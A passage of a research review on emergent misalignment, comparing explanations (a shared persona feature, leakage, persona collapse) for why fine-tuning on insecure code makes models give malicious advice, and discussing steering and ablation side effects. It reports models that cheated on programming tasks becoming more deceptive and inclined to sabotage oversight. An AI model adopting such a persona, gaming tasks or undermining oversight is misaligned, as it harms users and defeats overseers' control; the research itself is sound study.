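The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-235B's activations, which Costa and Vicente recorded for 1,000 characters. They calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry most of the variation. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². Three variances of 4 give 144/48 = 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102 ≈ 1.4. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratio at the final layer fell by 10.5 per cent, about 7 percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all the layers, the difference was only half a percentage point.

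"Collapse" is a strong word for this. The characters' average answers differed more from one another after training on insecure code, because so many moved to opposite ends of the scale. In Qwen3, coherence on open-ended questions fell from 99 to 51 after training on insecure code and to 46 after training on secure code, so both kinds of training did considerable damage unrelated to harmful content.

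### Telling the explanations apart

The most striking results fit both a shared feature and leakage. On either account the persona direction ends up active, so removing it during training should prevent misalignment and adding it should cause misalignment. If the feature is shared, training strengthens the persona because it helps the model produce the training answers, whereas under leakage the persona strengthens only because its direction lies close to another that helps.

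| Test | One shared feature | Leakage | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona direction during training and measure the narrow skill independently | The narrow skill becomes harder to learn | The model learns the narrow skill normally | Characters still become less distinct |
| Reduce the overlap between the narrow feature and the persona | Little change | Less misalignment | Little change |
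| Present the same flawed code as teaching material | Less misalignment, because the code no longer suggests a bad author | Similar misalignment, unless the framing activates different features | No clear prediction |
| Ask the fine-tuned model to play many characters | It still plays them well | It still plays most of them well | The characters become crude and inconsistent |

Nobody has yet run the first test cleanly. Nadaf's result is consistent with a shared feature, but the narrow score was bound to fall anyway. For insecure code, researchers could count security flaws with a program that does not measure alignment. They would also have to check that removing the direction had not damaged the model's general programming ability.

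The educational control supports a shared feature over leakage, at least in GPT-4o. Leakage can explain the result only if the new framing changes which features training strengthens, and the theory then needs to predict which ones.

The questionnaires provide some evidence of collapse, but collapse can't be necessary for misaligned answers, because Nadaf, and separately Wang and colleagues, produced them by steering models without changing their weights. Costa and Vicente think a model may shift to a darker character and lose the distinctions between characters at the same time. They propose repeating the harmful fine-tuning with an extra objective that preserves the original model's answers in character. If the assistant still became malicious, the shift would not depend on the collapse.

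Leakage and shared use may also be hard to separate in principle. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the directions for insecure code and toxic language lie close together because the two often occur together in training text, much as "December" and "Christmas" do. If so, the overlap between the directions partly represents a real association in the text.

On present evidence, a shared persona representation explains the most of the results. It accounts for the effect of steering, the result of the educational control and the ease of reversing the misalignment. Leakage may help explain why some training data activates the persona more than other data.

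### Is a persona a goal?

A persona can influence every answer without being a standard the model tries to meet. An actor playing a pessimist chooses gloomy words all evening but need not be trying to make the audience unhappy. Similarly, a sarcastic persona could lead a model to give terrible advice with no aim beyond sounding sarcastic.

In these experiments, after harmful fine-tuning, a representation of bad characters affects what the model recommends to users who have not asked for a story. This meets one test that representing a character's goal does not.

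The experiments don't show whether a model will change its methods to reach a goal. They mostly score single replies to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a model could produce all of those replies by imitating how a villain talks. To show that the model has a goal, researchers would have to give it a task with several steps, block its first way of doing harm and see whether it found another. They could then remove the persona direction and check whether the model stopped looking for alternatives while remaining competent at harmless tasks.

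A persona could still supply a goal. Knowing what a swindler is like includes knowing what swindlers want and how they adapt when a victim becomes suspicious. If the model uses that knowledge to choose its own actions, training has in effect given it a pointer to the swindler's goal. Wang and colleagues report that models that learned to cheat on real programming problems scored zero on the main misalignment test. However, these models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and their toxic persona feature was more active. This is a reason to look for a goal, but it does not show that the models had one.

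The experiments support the claim that narrow training can draw on a shared representation for harmful behaviour, but they do not yet show that this representation works as a goal.

### Side effects of steering and editing

If a direction has several uses, suppressing it to stop one use should affect the others. Most studies measure this only indirectly, by checking whether the model remains fluent or competent. Wang and colleagues, for example, limited their steering to strengths at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method tested. The benchmark did not measure whether steering towards one concept changed how the model handled others.

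A general test can miss a lot of damage to a model. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, had Llama-3.2-3B sort news stories into categories, then silenced the 30 per cent of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to a chosen category. Accuracy fell by 93 percentage points on that category and by 66 points on the others. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 53 to 51 per cent.

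They also tried silencing each neuron only when its activation was in the range typical of the chosen category. This removed the category just as thoroughly, with a loss of 48 points on the other categories instead of 66. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 instead of 12.8. Some of the damage therefore came from silencing neurons while they were serving other uses, but much of it remained with the more precise intervention.

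Some side effects come from pushing activations outside their normal range rather than from shared use. Shi and colleagues describe work by Cassano and colleagues (2026) on erasing concepts from image generators by setting their features to strongly negative values. The edits pushed many activations out of range, and between 43 and 61 per cent of the resulting pictures had visible defects, compared with 1 or 2 per cent from the unaltered generators. When the researchers used one method's features only to detect the unwanted concept, and replaced the affected parts of the image another way, that method's defect rate fell from 57 to 16 per cent.

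Some uses can be separated. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), a classifier was trained to guess people's professions from texts in which gender always predicted profession. A person read descriptions of 67 features in the underlying language model, Pythia-70M, and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the worst-classified group rose from 24 to 76 per cent, while switching off the same number of random features did not help. In models of brain recordings, by contrast, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) could not suppress information about age without also affecting information about disease.

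Steering against a persona during training can increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which subtracting a persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest that training compensated by strengthening the persona. Nadaf's method may have avoided this effect because it removes the direction, which sets its value to zero whatever training does.

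The most useful measurements of persona directions would test the uses they had before narrow training. Researchers could suppress the toxic persona feature in a misaligned GPT-4o, then ask the model to write a convincing swindler, summarise a report of a fraud and recognise a threatening message. If it did all three as well as it did without the suppression, and its advice to users became harmless, they would have separated the feature's new use in harmful advice from its old ones.
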